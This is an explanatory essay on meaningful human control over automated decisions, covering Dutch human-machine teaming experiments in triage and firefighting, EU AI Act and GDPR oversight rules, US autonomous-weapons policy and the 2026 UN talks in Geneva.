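If a nurse can examine only 84 of 400 rankings, somebody has to choose which 84. It would make sense to send her the ones that call for moral judgment and let the tool handle the rest. A group of Dutch researchers, most of them at the research organisation TNO or Delft University of Technology, has spent several years trying to design teams that work this way. They treat a moral decision as work that people and machines can divide between them.

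### Every moral decision to a person

The strictest rule for dividing moral decisions between people and machines comes from research on military teams. In *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams*, van Diggelen (2023) summarises a paper he wrote with Karel van den Bosch, Mark Neerincx and Marc Steen. Under their rule, humans make every moral decision and designers keep machines from making any, even machines that decide well. This gives humans the role that Scharre called moral agent.

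How much the rule forbids depends on what counts as a moral decision. Van Diggelen counts any decision that affects human values such as physical integrity, privacy, safety or equality, whether directly or through later decisions. Any place in the queue can affect somebody's safety, so almost every ranking would be a moral decision, and the rule would leave a triage tool with almost nothing to do.

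Van Diggelen can avoid this result because he allows people to exercise control in advance as well as in real time. This prior control resembles Baum and Laux's anticipatory correction. An army exercises it if it confines an armed land robot to open battlefields because civilians are more likely to be in towns. A hospital could decide in advance that danger to life outranks pain, and the tool would only apply that decision. But people make some decision in advance about every machine, so the rule forbids almost nothing if any earlier decision counts. It restricts anything only if the earlier decision covered the case that came up.

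Van Diggelen also describes two ways to divide the work while the machine is running. In one, the machine does the non-moral tasks, and a person takes over when she notices that a moral decision is needed. In the other, the machine detects the need and leaves the decision to her. Sparrow objected to weapons that work the second way, arguing that knowing when to call a human takes the same ability as making the moral decision. He is probably wrong about some cases, because a program needs no moral insight to detect that two patients need the same bed. But he is right about others, because a program might need a good deal of moral insight to recognise that calling out a patient's name in the waiting room could expose her to a violent husband.

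### Four patterns

*Allocation of Moral Decision-Making in Human-Agent Teams* (van der Waa, van Diggelen and colleagues, 2020) breaks a moral decision into smaller tasks, of which making the decision is only one. Somebody first has to notice that a situation raises moral considerations and judge whether they are important enough to need special care, a task called moral supervision. Somebody may also have to explain the moral context to whoever will decide. If a machine is to take part, somebody has to find out what people value and build that into the machine, which is called value elicitation.

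They then describe four "team design patterns", which are reusable plans for who does each job and when the work changes hands.

| Pattern | Who notices a moral question | Who decides it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Human moral decision maker | A person, who also follows the machine's ordinary work | The person |
| Supported moral decision-making | A person, who watches only for moral questions | The person, after the machine explains the situation |
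| Coactive moral decision-making | The machine, while a person is on standby | The person and the machine together |
| Autonomous moral decision-making | The machine | The machine, using values that people gave it beforehand |

Surveillance drones illustrate the first pattern. The drones search an area on their own, but profiling a person (classifying them by how they look and move) invades their privacy, and not profiling them may endanger others. An operator therefore monitors each drone's planned actions and steps in before it profiles or warns anyone. She loses track when there are too many drones and becomes drowsy when she has too little to do. In both cases, a drone makes the moral decision because nobody stops it.

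The second pattern frees the human from routine supervision. Van der Waa and colleagues imagine a surgical robot operating on a patient when a complication threatens his welfare. A doctor interrupts to treat the complication. The robot has a record of what the patient said about the quality of life he wanted, and the treatment might leave him worse off than he was willing to accept. The robot reminds the doctor of this and shows how each option would affect him, and she decides. The danger is that what the robot mentions may steer her decision.

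In the coactive pattern, the surgeon can do other work until the robot calls her because its next step could affect the patient's life in an unexpected way. She then takes part by remote control while the robot supplies information, explains its reasoning and may rule out some options. The handover takes time that a bleeding patient may not have. The surgeon also cannot step in if the robot fails to call her.

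Under the autonomous pattern, doctors state their values, the robot operates and makes any moral decisions alone, and the doctors update the values from time to time. The pattern is attractive because people can trace each decision back to what the doctors said. Van der Waa and colleagues considered it impossible with 2020 technology, and they doubted whether anyone could elicit values well enough.

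Each pattern leaves the person less to do than the last, and from the third onwards she also no longer decides what counts as a moral question. This matters because someone has to judge whether the moral side of a situation is *sufficiently* important, which is how van der Waa and colleagues define a morally sensitive situation.

They list the human's responsibility for every moral decision made or missed as an advantage of the first two patterns. But giving her that duty does not by itself make her blameworthy for a decision she missed. They warn that the first pattern, wrongly applied, could make her an "ethical scapegoat". They also acknowledge that their method assumes a team can divide moral decisions as tasks, so it cannot help anyone who disputes this. Dekker and Woods would dispute it, since they held that moving one task to a machine changes the tasks left to people.

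### Seven health workers and a triage program

A triage experiment gave some support to Dekker and Woods. Van der Waa, Verdult and colleagues (2021), in *Moral Decision Making in Human-Agent Teams*, asked seven health professionals to sort patients in a simulated pandemic. In each round, 16 patients arrived, and the professional sent each one to intensive care, to a ward, or home. There were too few beds, and patients grew sicker while they waited. Each professional worked alone first, then with a program under three designs that differ somewhat from the four patterns of 2020.

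With the first design, the program gave advice and the professionals made every decision. Many changed their minds when the advice differed from their own view. One explained that "all those other doctors probably know best", but the advice came from the answers of ten people with no medical expertise. The professionals still said they had enough control and felt strongly responsible for the patients.

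In the second design, the program decided the ordinary cases and passed the moral ones to the professionals. In practice, the moral cases were patients with equal scores who were competing for one remaining bed. The professionals valued being able to overrule this division, but most found it hard to keep track of the patients. Whenever the program put someone in intensive care, it used up a bed that the professional might have wanted for somebody else. The program's supposedly ordinary decisions therefore helped determine which moral decisions arose and what options were left.

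Under the third design, the program decided everything, using values that each professional had given in a questionnaire. The professionals could watch but not intervene. They disliked this and did not feel responsible for the results. None of them felt that answering the questionnaire had given them control.

That feeling was partly accurate. The program scored each patient's symptoms from 1 to 3, then added or subtracted a quarter of a point for each of up to four preferences, concerning age, sex, profession and family. A score of 2.5 meant intensive care. The professionals had chosen the direction of each preference, but the researchers had chosen which traits to ask about and the weight of each preference.

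The program could also provide explanations that included its confidence level, the facts that had counted or the reasons for favoring one option over another. The professionals rarely read these explanations because they felt rushed. One said that reading one explanation meant missing three other patients. But afterwards they all called the explanations useful, so a hospital that only asked its staff whether they liked them would get a misleading answer.

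Seven people are too few to show how common any of these reactions is. The designs also came in the same order for everyone, so tiredness or practice may have affected opinions of the last one. The paper is also inconsistent about how many of the professionals preferred the design that gave advice, putting the number at three, five or all of them in different places.

### Three kinds of control

*Measuring meaningful human control in human–AI teaming* (2025) describes a later experiment in which Van den Bosch, Van Diggelen and colleagues tried to measure control instead of relying mainly on interviews. They distinguish three kinds. Subjective control is the person's sense of being in charge. Normative control is the ability to make the team follow outside rules, such as medical guidelines. Moral control is the ability to make it follow the person's own values.

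Their 21 participants, who had no medical background, played a doctor with three intensive care beds and six ward beds. They worked first alone and then under much the same three designs, this time in random order. An ambulance nurse with more than 20 years' experience had judged in advance which decisions would comply with the guidelines for each patient.

Overall, 54 percent of decisions complied. Participants did best when they divided the patients with the program, and next best when they took its advice. When the program decided alone, compliance was not significantly higher than when people worked without it. More simulated patients survived under the two designs that kept people involved than under the autonomous one. These results suggest that a mixed team can do better than either member alone, but they depend on this particular program, and a better one might have done best by itself.

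The other two measures were less informative. Participants' ratings of their own control did not differ significantly between the designs, although the abstract suggests they did. To measure moral control, the researchers compared each decision with the values the participant had stated beforehand, and found no relationship under any design. They blame their blunt questions about values. The scoring may also have been at fault, because the result was near zero even for the autonomous program, which had the stated values built in.

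The measure of normative control is also flawed for triage because the ambulance nurse judged each patient separately, without considering how many beds were left. Van den Bosch and colleagues believe that some participants broke the guidelines for one patient to save a bed for a sicker one who might arrive later. If so, the measure counted those decisions as lost control, even though they may have been the participants' best moral judgments. The researchers could not tell how often this happened.

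### Fires and a cut-off

Both triage studies used simple rules for passing decisions to people. Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman (2025), in *Agent Allocation of Moral Decisions in Human-Agent Teams*, used a score. They worked with the Rotterdam Fire Brigade to build a simulation in which a person and a robot search a burning building for victims. Before each major decision, the robot's program estimated the decision's moral sensitivity from 0 to 6. If the estimate exceeded a cut-off, the program gave the decision to the person, and otherwise kept it. The person could always reverse this allocation.

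The estimates came from a survey. Firefighters named the facts that mattered, 54 other people rated the moral sensitivity of various situations, and the researchers fitted a formula to the ratings for each of four types of decision. For sending firefighters in to rescue a badly injured victim, the formula is

M = 6.47 − 0.05R − 1.91L − 0.48D

where M is moral sensitivity and R is the number of minutes before the building may collapse. L is 1 if the temperature is below the safety limit and 0 if it is above it. D is 1 if the victim is close to the source of the fire and 0 if not. With 40 minutes left, a high temperature and a victim far from the source, M is 6.47 − 2, or 4.47. With 20 minutes left it rises to 5.47. The formula therefore tends to give people these decisions when they have the least time to make them.

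The researchers chose the cut-offs using another question from the same survey, about how comfortable people would be if a program made each decision. People went from comfortable to uncomfortable at a sensitivity of about 4.2. The researchers built one program with a cut-off of 3.5 and a more autonomous one with a cut-off of 5.0. The first program would pass a decision scoring 4.47 to the person, while the second would make that decision itself.

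All 72 participants worked with both programs. The less autonomous one gave them 71 percent of the decisions, and the other gave them 19 percent. They trusted the less autonomous program more on moral matters and agreed more often with how it divided the work. They did not consider it more competent, and the share of victims rescued was about the same with both.

Verhagen and colleagues also varied the explanations. One group saw the likely good and bad consequences of each option, one saw how much each fact had added to the score, and one got neither. People who saw the consequences took more decisions back from the program, especially the more sensitive ones. This is encouraging because their explanation drew attention to what might happen to the victims instead of how the program worked.

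The study offers mixed evidence for the researchers' conclusion that people prefer more involvement. Only 53 percent of the 72 participants noticed any difference between the programs, and 58 percent of those, or about 22 people, preferred the less autonomous one. When the more autonomous program kept decisions that scored 4.2 or higher, participants took back only 27 percent of them. Many people may like being asked to decide without being ready to insist on it. The participants came from the researchers' university and personal contacts, and nearly all were under 35, so experienced firefighters might behave differently.

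The less autonomous program also scored higher for meaningful human control, by 51 to 47 out of 100. Part of that gap may come from how the researchers calculated the score. They counted leaving the program with a decision above 4.2 as an error. People who went along with the less autonomous program could not make this error, because it handed them every decision above 3.5.

### Scoring the triage decisions

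The same method is easy to apply to the emergency department. Suppose the hospital uses the 0-to-6 scale and the tool gives five decisions the invented scores below. "Nurse" means the decision goes to her.

| Decision | Score | Cut-off 3.5 | Cut-off 4.2 | Cut-off 5.0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Which of two sprained wrists to treat first | 0.6 | Tool | Tool | Tool |
| Whether a man with stomach pain can wait | 1.8 | Tool | Tool | Tool |
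| Whether a woman in severe pain goes ahead of a man with a slight risk of something serious | 3.9 | Nurse | Tool | Tool |
| Whether a confused old man who keeps asking to go home may leave | 4.6 | Nurse | Nurse | Tool |
| Which of two equally urgent patients sees the only free doctor | 5.7 | Nurse | Nurse | Nurse |

The method spares the nurse from handling the sprained wrists, and at any of these cut-offs she decides between the two equally urgent patients, where there is most reason to use her judgment. But at every cut-off the tool handles the man with stomach pain, who is having a heart attack. His case gets a low score because it involves a factual mistake but no moral dilemma. A hospital that sends the nurse only morally sensitive cases still needs another way to catch factual errors.

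The cut-off also depends on staffing. Suppose that 84 of the shift's 400 decisions score above 4.2, and the nurse has time to examine 84, so 4.2 seems sensible. If the hospital then gives her other duties and she has time for only 40, the managers will be tempted to raise the cut-off to 5.0. The tool would then decide the question about the confused old man, even though it would be as much a moral question as before.

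### Who decides what counts as moral

The method is supposed to reserve moral decisions for people, but giving the woman in pain a score of 3.9 is itself a moral decision. Someone who thought that pain mattered as much as danger might have scored her case at 5. Because 3.9 is below the cut-off of 4.2, the tool handles her case. It applies its builders' view of how much pain counts, and the nurse never gets the chance to question that view.

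If the tool scores the cases by its own criteria, it makes a moral decision that van Diggelen's rule forbids. If the nurse scores them herself, she must look at all 400, and the method saves her no work. The obvious way out is for people to settle the scoring and the cut-off in advance, as Verhagen and colleagues did with their survey. The tool then applies a human judgment, and the hospital can name the people who made it. This answers the objection that a machine has decided which decisions are moral, but it does not show that the people who set the cut-off decided well, or that their judgment covers the cases that later arise.

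Verhagen and colleagues concede that their 4.2 "remains subjective", because there is no absolute truth about when a human should decide. They defend it as grounded in human judgments rather than arbitrary. But people's comfort with a program is an odd measure of what it may decide. If the public grew used to machines, its discomfort would begin at a higher score and humans would make fewer of the decisions, even though patients would be owed the same as before. An average also hides disagreement between someone who would let a program decide almost anything and someone who would let it decide nothing.

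A formula can also produce results that nobody intended. The fire study has another formula, for sending firefighters in to find the source of the fire. With 120 minutes left and the temperature close to the limit, it gives 4.94 for one victim and 4.44 for several. A cut-off of 4.7 would therefore send the decision to a person when there was one victim and leave it with the program when there were several. The program would act on this difference even though it may be an accident of the survey.

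The values that people build into a program can hide a moral conflict from them. In the experiment by van den Bosch and colleagues, the program passed patients to the participant when their scores were within half a point of each other. Suppose a single man and a married woman both have moderate symptoms and average fitness, and are otherwise alike. If the participant has no preferences, both patients score 2.0 and the participant decides between them. But if the participant has said in a questionnaire that women and married people should have priority, the researchers' formula raises the woman's score to 2.4 and lowers the man's to 1.6. Because the gap is now 0.8, the program can give the woman a ward bed and send the man home without asking the participant, although many people would think that a person should face this kind of decision directly.

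Setting the cut-off in advance is therefore acceptable only if the hospital treats it as a moral decision. The people who set it should be able to explain to a patient's family why a case like their relative's went to the tool. They should choose the cut-off before they look at the rota, then hire enough nurses or slow the queue to match. The nurse needs the right to take over any case, whatever its score.

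Somebody should also check some cases below the cut-off. If the nurse used 64 of her 84 checks on the highest scores and picked the other 20 at random from the remaining 336 cases, she would have only a 6 percent chance of picking the man with stomach pain. But if one in a hundred of the low-scoring cases were seriously misjudged, she would find such a case about once in five shifts. The managers would then learn that some cases were being scored too low, though too late for some patients.

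### Teams that a machine directs

A program that chooses which patients a nurse examines is already directing part of her work. Sparrow and Henschke expect machines to direct much more of people's work in war. They reason that software is improving faster than robots. Machines can already combine reports from drones, satellites and cameras to find targets, but they struggle to cross mud, clear a building or load a ship's weapons. So it will often be easier to replace the person who gives orders than the people who carry them out. Sparrow and Henschke call a team in which a machine directs people a minotaur, after the monster with a bull's head and a man's body.

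They point to workplaces that already run this way. In Amazon's warehouses, software tells workers what to collect and where to find it. The software chooses storage locations that save time, so nobody could find the goods without it. Software also sets many lorry drivers' destinations and routes, and monitors their driving.

Scharre's case for keeping people in charge rests partly on an American gun system that shoots down rockets and mortar shells. It can fire without human help, but army doctrine requires a person to authorise each target, to reduce the risk of friendly fire. Sparrow and Henschke later use the same danger to argue the opposite. They think that as fighting speeds up, giving some command functions to AI will prevent friendly-fire deaths, and that there will often be an ethical reason to put soldiers under its direction. On friendly fire, the dispute is about whether people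 or machines make fewer mistakes, and the answer could change as machines improve.

Scharre also argues that machines lack the moral judgment needed in unexpected situations. Sparrow and Henschke reply that the setting often makes the judgment easy. For example, every enemy submarine in a particular area may be a legitimate target, and existing software can tell a submarine from a civilian vessel. This is a good reply for the open sea, but it applies poorly to a town. Command also involves more than choosing lawful targets. A program that sends one soldier through a door ahead of another decides who is more likely to die, a decision that van Diggelen's rule would reserve for a person.

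A soldier directed by a program could still keep a moral function if she can see what she is about to do. Suppose the program sends her into a room to shoot an armed man, and she finds a boy with a toy gun. She can hold her fire, and her refusal may be the only sign that the program was wrong. A soldier who loads shells for a target many miles away can't see who is there, so if he refused, he would be guessing. In a team run by a machine, moral judgment would therefore survive best among the people closest to those affected, provided that they may disobey the machine and can reach a human commander who will listen. Similarly, if a nurse passes a man who is grey and sweating while fetching the patient her handheld device has assigned, she can help him only if the hospital lets her stop.

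Verhagen and colleagues suggest studying a different arrangement, in which the person does the work and the machine oversees her. They think this could tie moral actions more closely to people who are responsible for them. In the emergency department, the nurse would look at each patient and rank him herself before the tool warned her of any ranking that seemed dangerous. Verhagen and colleagues also point out that if the tool could overrule her instead of only warning her, nobody might be responsible for a wrong intervention. The arrangement also requires enough nurses to rank everyone, an expense that hospitals buy triage tools to avoid.

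## What law and military policy ask the human to do

Some rules already set terms for the people who oversee machines, so a hospital that wants to save money on nurses cannot arrange the work however it likes. A rule may give the overseer moral duties, such as judging whether a decision is fair or answering for it, or only technical duties, such as spotting faults. It may instead require only that someone be present.

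### Five abilities and no duties

The European Union's AI Act puts strict requirements on uses of AI that it classes as high-risk. These include credit scoring, hiring, much police work and emergency patient triage. The Act distinguishes a system's provider, which develops it, from its deployer, which uses it. In the triage case, the company is the provider and the hospital is the deployer.

Article 14 requires the company to design its tool so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use (European Commission, *Article 14*, consolidated text of July 2026). This oversight is meant to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The company must supply the tool in a way that enables the overseer, "as appropriate and proportionate", to do five things.

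| What the overseer must be able to do | Example from the triage case | Kind of task |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for faults | The nurse knows that the tool underrates stomach pain | Technical |
| Stay aware of automation bias | She knows that she may be agreeing out of habit | Technical |
| Interpret the output correctly | She does not read a low rank as proof that a patient is well | Technical |
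| Decide not to use the system, or override its output | She moves the man up the queue | Technical or moral, depending on her reason |
| Intervene, or stop the system safely | She switches the tool off | Technical or moral, depending on her reason |

The item on automation bias is hard to enforce. An inspector can check that the manual warns of the bias, but not whether the nurse remembered the warning on a busy evening. A nurse who remembers it may still defer to the tool. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis from 2025, finds that the Act, by focusing on providers, does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. In the triage case, the context includes the forty patients, a number the hospital set.

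The power to override leaves the most room for moral judgment. It applies "in any particular situation", and the article does not limit the overseer's reasons to technical faults. A nurse who thought the tool gave too little weight to a woman's pain could overrule it for that reason. Stopping the tool is more complicated, because the article requires it to halt in a safe state. For a queue of patients, that requires enough nurses to rank them by hand, which is similar to Miller's condition for shutting down a weapon.

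All five items describe what the overseer must be *able* to do. Article 14 requires the company to make oversight possible but requires nothing of the nurse. If she understood the tool perfectly and never overrode it, neither she nor the company would have broken this article. Any duty she has to use these abilities comes from her employment contract or from the professional duties of nursing.

For most systems, a person on the loop is also enough. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd. The organisation using it may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. If each wrongly confirms one false match in five, and their mistakes are unrelated, only one false match in 25 gets past both. If the same lookalikes fool both people, the second check adds very little. EU or national lawmakers can waive the rule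 for policing, migration, border control and asylum where they consider two checks disproportionate. A false match can do great harm in these areas.

### What the hospital owes the overseer

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. These requirements resemble Sterz and colleagues' conditions for effective oversight, except that none of them concerns the overseer's intentions.

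The article sets no limit on how many decisions one person may oversee, and it lets the hospital organise its own resources. A lawyer for the nurse would probably rely on the word "support" and argue that the hospital has not supported her if it gives her forty patients to watch. A court could accept that argument, but the wording leaves the question open.

Article 26 also requires the hospital to act if it has reason to think that the tool may be dangerous even when staff use it as instructed. The hospital must tell the company and the authorities without undue delay and suspend the tool. A nurse who tells her manager that the tool keeps underrating stomach pain may give the hospital such a reason, and her report could protect far more patients than moving one man up the queue.

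The hospital must also tell patients that it uses such a system, and keep the system's logs for at least six months where it controls them. Under Article 86, people seriously harmed by such a decision can ask the organisation for a clear explanation of the part the system played. This duty to justify is moral in the sense used here, but the Act gives it to the hospital, which could have a manager provide the explanation instead of the nurse.

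### When the duties begin

Neither article applies yet to high-risk systems. Most of these duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, postponed them. Systems on the Act's list of high-risk uses must now comply from 2 December 2027, and AI built into regulated products such as medical devices from 2 August 2028. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the same dates. According to the regulation's preamble, technical standards and national enforcement bodies were not ready.

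The high-risk rules will apply to a system already on the market before the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed. A private hospital that installed its triage tool in 2026 and never changed it might therefore never have to give its nurses what Article 26 requires.

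The amendments also weakened a general duty to train staff. Organisations previously had to ensure that staff knew enough about AI, and now have to take measures to support the development of that knowledge, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The July text of Article 26, in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*, still requires that overseers of high-risk systems be given the necessary training.

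### When a person counts as involved

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation can still make such a decision if a contract requires it, if a law authorises it or if the person explicitly consents. The conditions are tighter for decisions based on health data.

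When the organisation relies on a contract or on consent, the person affected by the decision can ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Somebody then has to listen and reconsider, which comes closer to a moral duty than anything in Article 14 of the AI Act. But this helps only people who have time to complain, and the man with stomach pain could not have contested his place in the queue before he died.

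The word "solely" could let an organisation evade the rule by adding a clerk who signs everything, as Green describes. European data protection authorities anticipated this in guidance they first adopted in 2017. They wrote that oversight must be more than a "token gesture", and that the person must consider all the relevant data and have the authority and competence to change the decision. On this reading, neither the clerk nor a nurse who never looked at the patient provides the required oversight.

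The Court of Justice of the European Union went further in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German company that sells credit scores. A bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA. The applicant asked how SCHUFA had calculated the score, and the company gave only general information. SCHUFA argued that it merely supplied scores and that its customers made the decisions.

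The Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to grant a contract. It reasoned that the law's protection would otherwise have a gap, because Article 22 would not cover the company that calculated the score and the bank would usually be unable to explain the score. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led to a refusal in almost all cases. Having an employee at the end of the process is therefore not necessarily enough to make a decision human if an earlier score has largely settled it.

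This is a sensible way to treat clerks whose role is only for show, but it is harder to apply to careful people. A loan officer might examine every application thoroughly and agree with the score 98 times out of 100 because it is usually right. A colleague who accepts every score without opening the files would have almost the same rate of agreement. To tell them apart, a court would have to find out what each officer looked at and whether they would have noticed a wrong score.

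The law may change again. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed letting organisations rely on the contract exception even where a person could have made the decision. White & Case noted in its summary of the July amendments that the proposed GDPR changes were still under negotiation.

### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The AI Act does not cover systems used only for military purposes. According to *A Human-Centric Framework* (Deveraux, 2026), a study for the US Army War College, the main US policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and last updated in 2023. The directive requires the armed services to design such weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

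The directive does not require a person to approve each target. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that can select and engage targets after activation without further intervention by an operator. The weapon must complete its attacks within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it has to break off or get new instructions from a person. Developers also need approval from senior officials and have to test the weapon under realistic conditions.

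"Appropriate" is flexible for a reason, since people defending a ship against missiles have less time to judge than people planning a strike on a bridge. But the word doesn't specify what a commander has to do before launching a weapon, even though Deveraux counts it nearly two dozen times in the short directive. The directive requires "appropriate care" in using these weapons and compliance with the law of war and other applicable rules. Deveraux points out that the same requirements could apply to any weapon.

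He thinks the debate focuses too much on what an operator can do after activating a weapon. By then, people have already designed the weapon, given it a mission and chosen when and where to use it, so he considers a human to be always in the loop. He wants the Pentagon to define judgment across the whole engagement, and proposes four "pillars".

- Certification: the people who plan and launch these missions would need special training, including simulated missions that test them in complex situations.
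- Authority: policy would state which commanders may release which weapons. A division might control those that operate deep in enemy territory, while a battalion could release less controversial ones.
- Restrictions: a checklist would make planners settle where the weapon may go, what it may attack, how long it may operate without human contact and why the mission needs it.
- Accountability: units would report and investigate unintended attacks and share the lessons, perhaps through a database like the one the military keeps for aviation safety.

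Deveraux takes the standard of judgment from Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense. Work considers it met if a person has deliberately decided on a lawful attack and the use of the weapon follows directly from that decision. A trained and certified staff that planned a lawful attack would therefore have exercised enough judgment. The commander would still have a moral duty to decide whether the attack is right, but many of the operator's duties would be technical.

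Like the distant control that Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe, Deveraux's proposal gives planners time to think. But he defines the loop so broadly that no weapon could be outside human control. On that definition, being under human control is no longer a reason to approve of a weapon, and the checklist has to separate good plans from bad ones.

One of his examples shows how much the checklist would have to cover. He imagines a weapon that searches enemy territory for command posts by looking for tents with heavy radio emissions. A field hospital might fit that description. One commander might think of this and exclude areas where hospitals are likely to be, and another might not. Both could have deliberately decided to carry out a lawful attack, so both could claim to meet Work's standard, even though only one had considered the patients.

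The Low Cost Autonomous Attack Submunition, which the American military developed after the Cold War, could search an area for vehicles and destroy them. Deveraux quotes Work's explanation that the Pentagon never fielded it, despite successful tests, because leaders feared it would attack the wrong targets, especially as it searched a larger area or flew for longer. This suggests that the limits should be tightest on search area and flight time. As time passes, the commander's judgment is less likely to fit what the weapon finds.

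The directive also requires the relevant personnel to be able to explain what the system does. C. Anthony Pfaff, who directs the institute that published Deveraux's study, thinks explainability probably matters more than accuracy in such decisions, because it allows commanders to assess the risks. Deveraux doubts that explainability will always be feasible with machine learning, and expects that the policy may have to rely more on audits after the event. An audit could improve later missions, but it would come too late to give the commander of the audited mission the knowledge that responsibility requires.

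Deveraux wants investigators to look at design, training and intelligence as well as the person who launched the weapon, and he says a commander need not lose his job when a mission goes wrong. This would make it harder to treat the operator as a moral crumple zone. But his accountability pillar is mostly about learning from accidents, and it does less for families who want somebody to answer for a death.

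### A dispute over a contract

In early 2026 the AI company Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that select and attack targets with no human involved. The Pentagon insisted on being free to use the models for any lawful purpose. When Anthropic did not agree, the Pentagon moved to designate it a supply-chain risk, and the company sued.

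Anthropic objected to fully autonomous weapons mainly on grounds of reliability. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that current models were not reliable enough for such weapons, but accepted that the weapons might prove critical to national defence. On this view, human involvement is a means to better decisions and would no longer be needed once the models were good enough.

OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon at about the same time. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the agreement included the principle of human responsibility for the use of force. That principle does not by itself exclude the use that Anthropic refused, because a commander can be responsible for releasing a weapon that then chooses its targets alone.

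### The talks in Geneva

Governments have had similar trouble separating responsibility from control. They discuss autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty that restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers. In 2019 the treaty's expert group agreed that humans must retain responsibility for decisions on the use of weapons, because "accountability cannot be transferred to machines". The group added that this responsibility should be considered across a weapon's entire life cycle.

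The principle is not legally binding, but under it governments cannot use the excuse that the machine made the decision. It does not specify which human is responsible, or what that person must have known and been able to do. A state could follow the wording by naming a commander for every weapon, even if he did not understand the weapon assigned to him. He would then be in much the same position as a nurse with forty patients.

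In 2023 the group concluded that states developing these weapons should restrict the weapons' targets and the duration, area and scale of their operations, and should train the people who use them. Delegates still disagreed about the main terms. Some found "meaningful human control" and "appropriate human judgment" too vague, and in 2024 Russia argued that meaningful human control had no general relation to law and only politicised the discussion.

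The treaty's members held a review conference in Geneva in November 2026. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a binding agreement by the end of the year, and Brazil, Austria and five other countries proposed opening negotiations. The Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) reports that the conference instead agreed on 21 November to spend two more years working on a possible accord. Activists blamed Russia and the United States for blocking stronger language, and said that drones able to strike on their own were already in use in some conflicts.

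*UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (Anews, 2026) reports that the expert group can recommend whether the result should be legally binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the missed opportunity and noted that 163 states had backed negotiations in a UN General Assembly committee the month before. It wants a treaty that bans autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or directly target people, and restricts the rest.

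The Red Cross proposal would support the moral agent view more strongly than the 2019 principle does. If no machine may select a person as a target, a human has to make that decision, however accurate machines become. A human could satisfy the 2019 principle by answering for what the machine had decided.

### Whether an overseer may refuse

The European and American rules mainly require organisations to build or arrange systems so that people *can* judge and intervene. They specify much less about what those people must then do. Each also depends on a word that someone else must define, such as "necessary" support or "appropriate" judgment. All of them require more than a person's mere presence, but an organisation that wants little more than that could argue that it complies.

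An overseer who cannot do the job properly needs to be able to refuse it. The AI Act only partly helps her. Article 14 requires that she be able to override the tool, and Article 26 requires that she have the authority to oversee it. A hospital that punished every override could hardly claim to have given her that authority, but neither article prohibits the hospital from disciplining or dismissing her. The Act also extends EU whistleblower protection to people who report breaches of it. This would help a nurse who reported the hospital to the authorities for giving her no real authority, but not obviously one who simply refused to confirm rankings she had no time to examine.

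Soldiers have less freedom to refuse, because American military law requires them to obey lawful orders. A soldier who refuses because she thinks an order is unlawful risks punishment if a court disagrees. An order to launch an autonomous weapon may be lawful even if the operator knows too little about the target to judge the attack. None of Deveraux's pillars gives her a right to decline such an order, though a commander could add that right to the checklist.

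One European law, the Platform Work Directive of 2024, expressly protects the people who oversee automated systems. It covers companies that organise work through apps, such as deliveries and taxi rides, and member states must write it into national law by 2 December 2026. These companies must have enough people to oversee their automated systems, and must give those people the authority to override decisions. The directive protects them from dismissal, discipline and other adverse treatment for doing this work. It also requires a human to make any decision to suspend or close a worker's account.

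A delivery company that dismissed an overseer for reversing a courier's suspension would therefore break a rule written to protect overseers. No such rule protects a triage nurse whose hospital dismisses her for moving too many patients up the queue, so she would have to rely on ordinary employment law, her union or her professional standing as a nurse.
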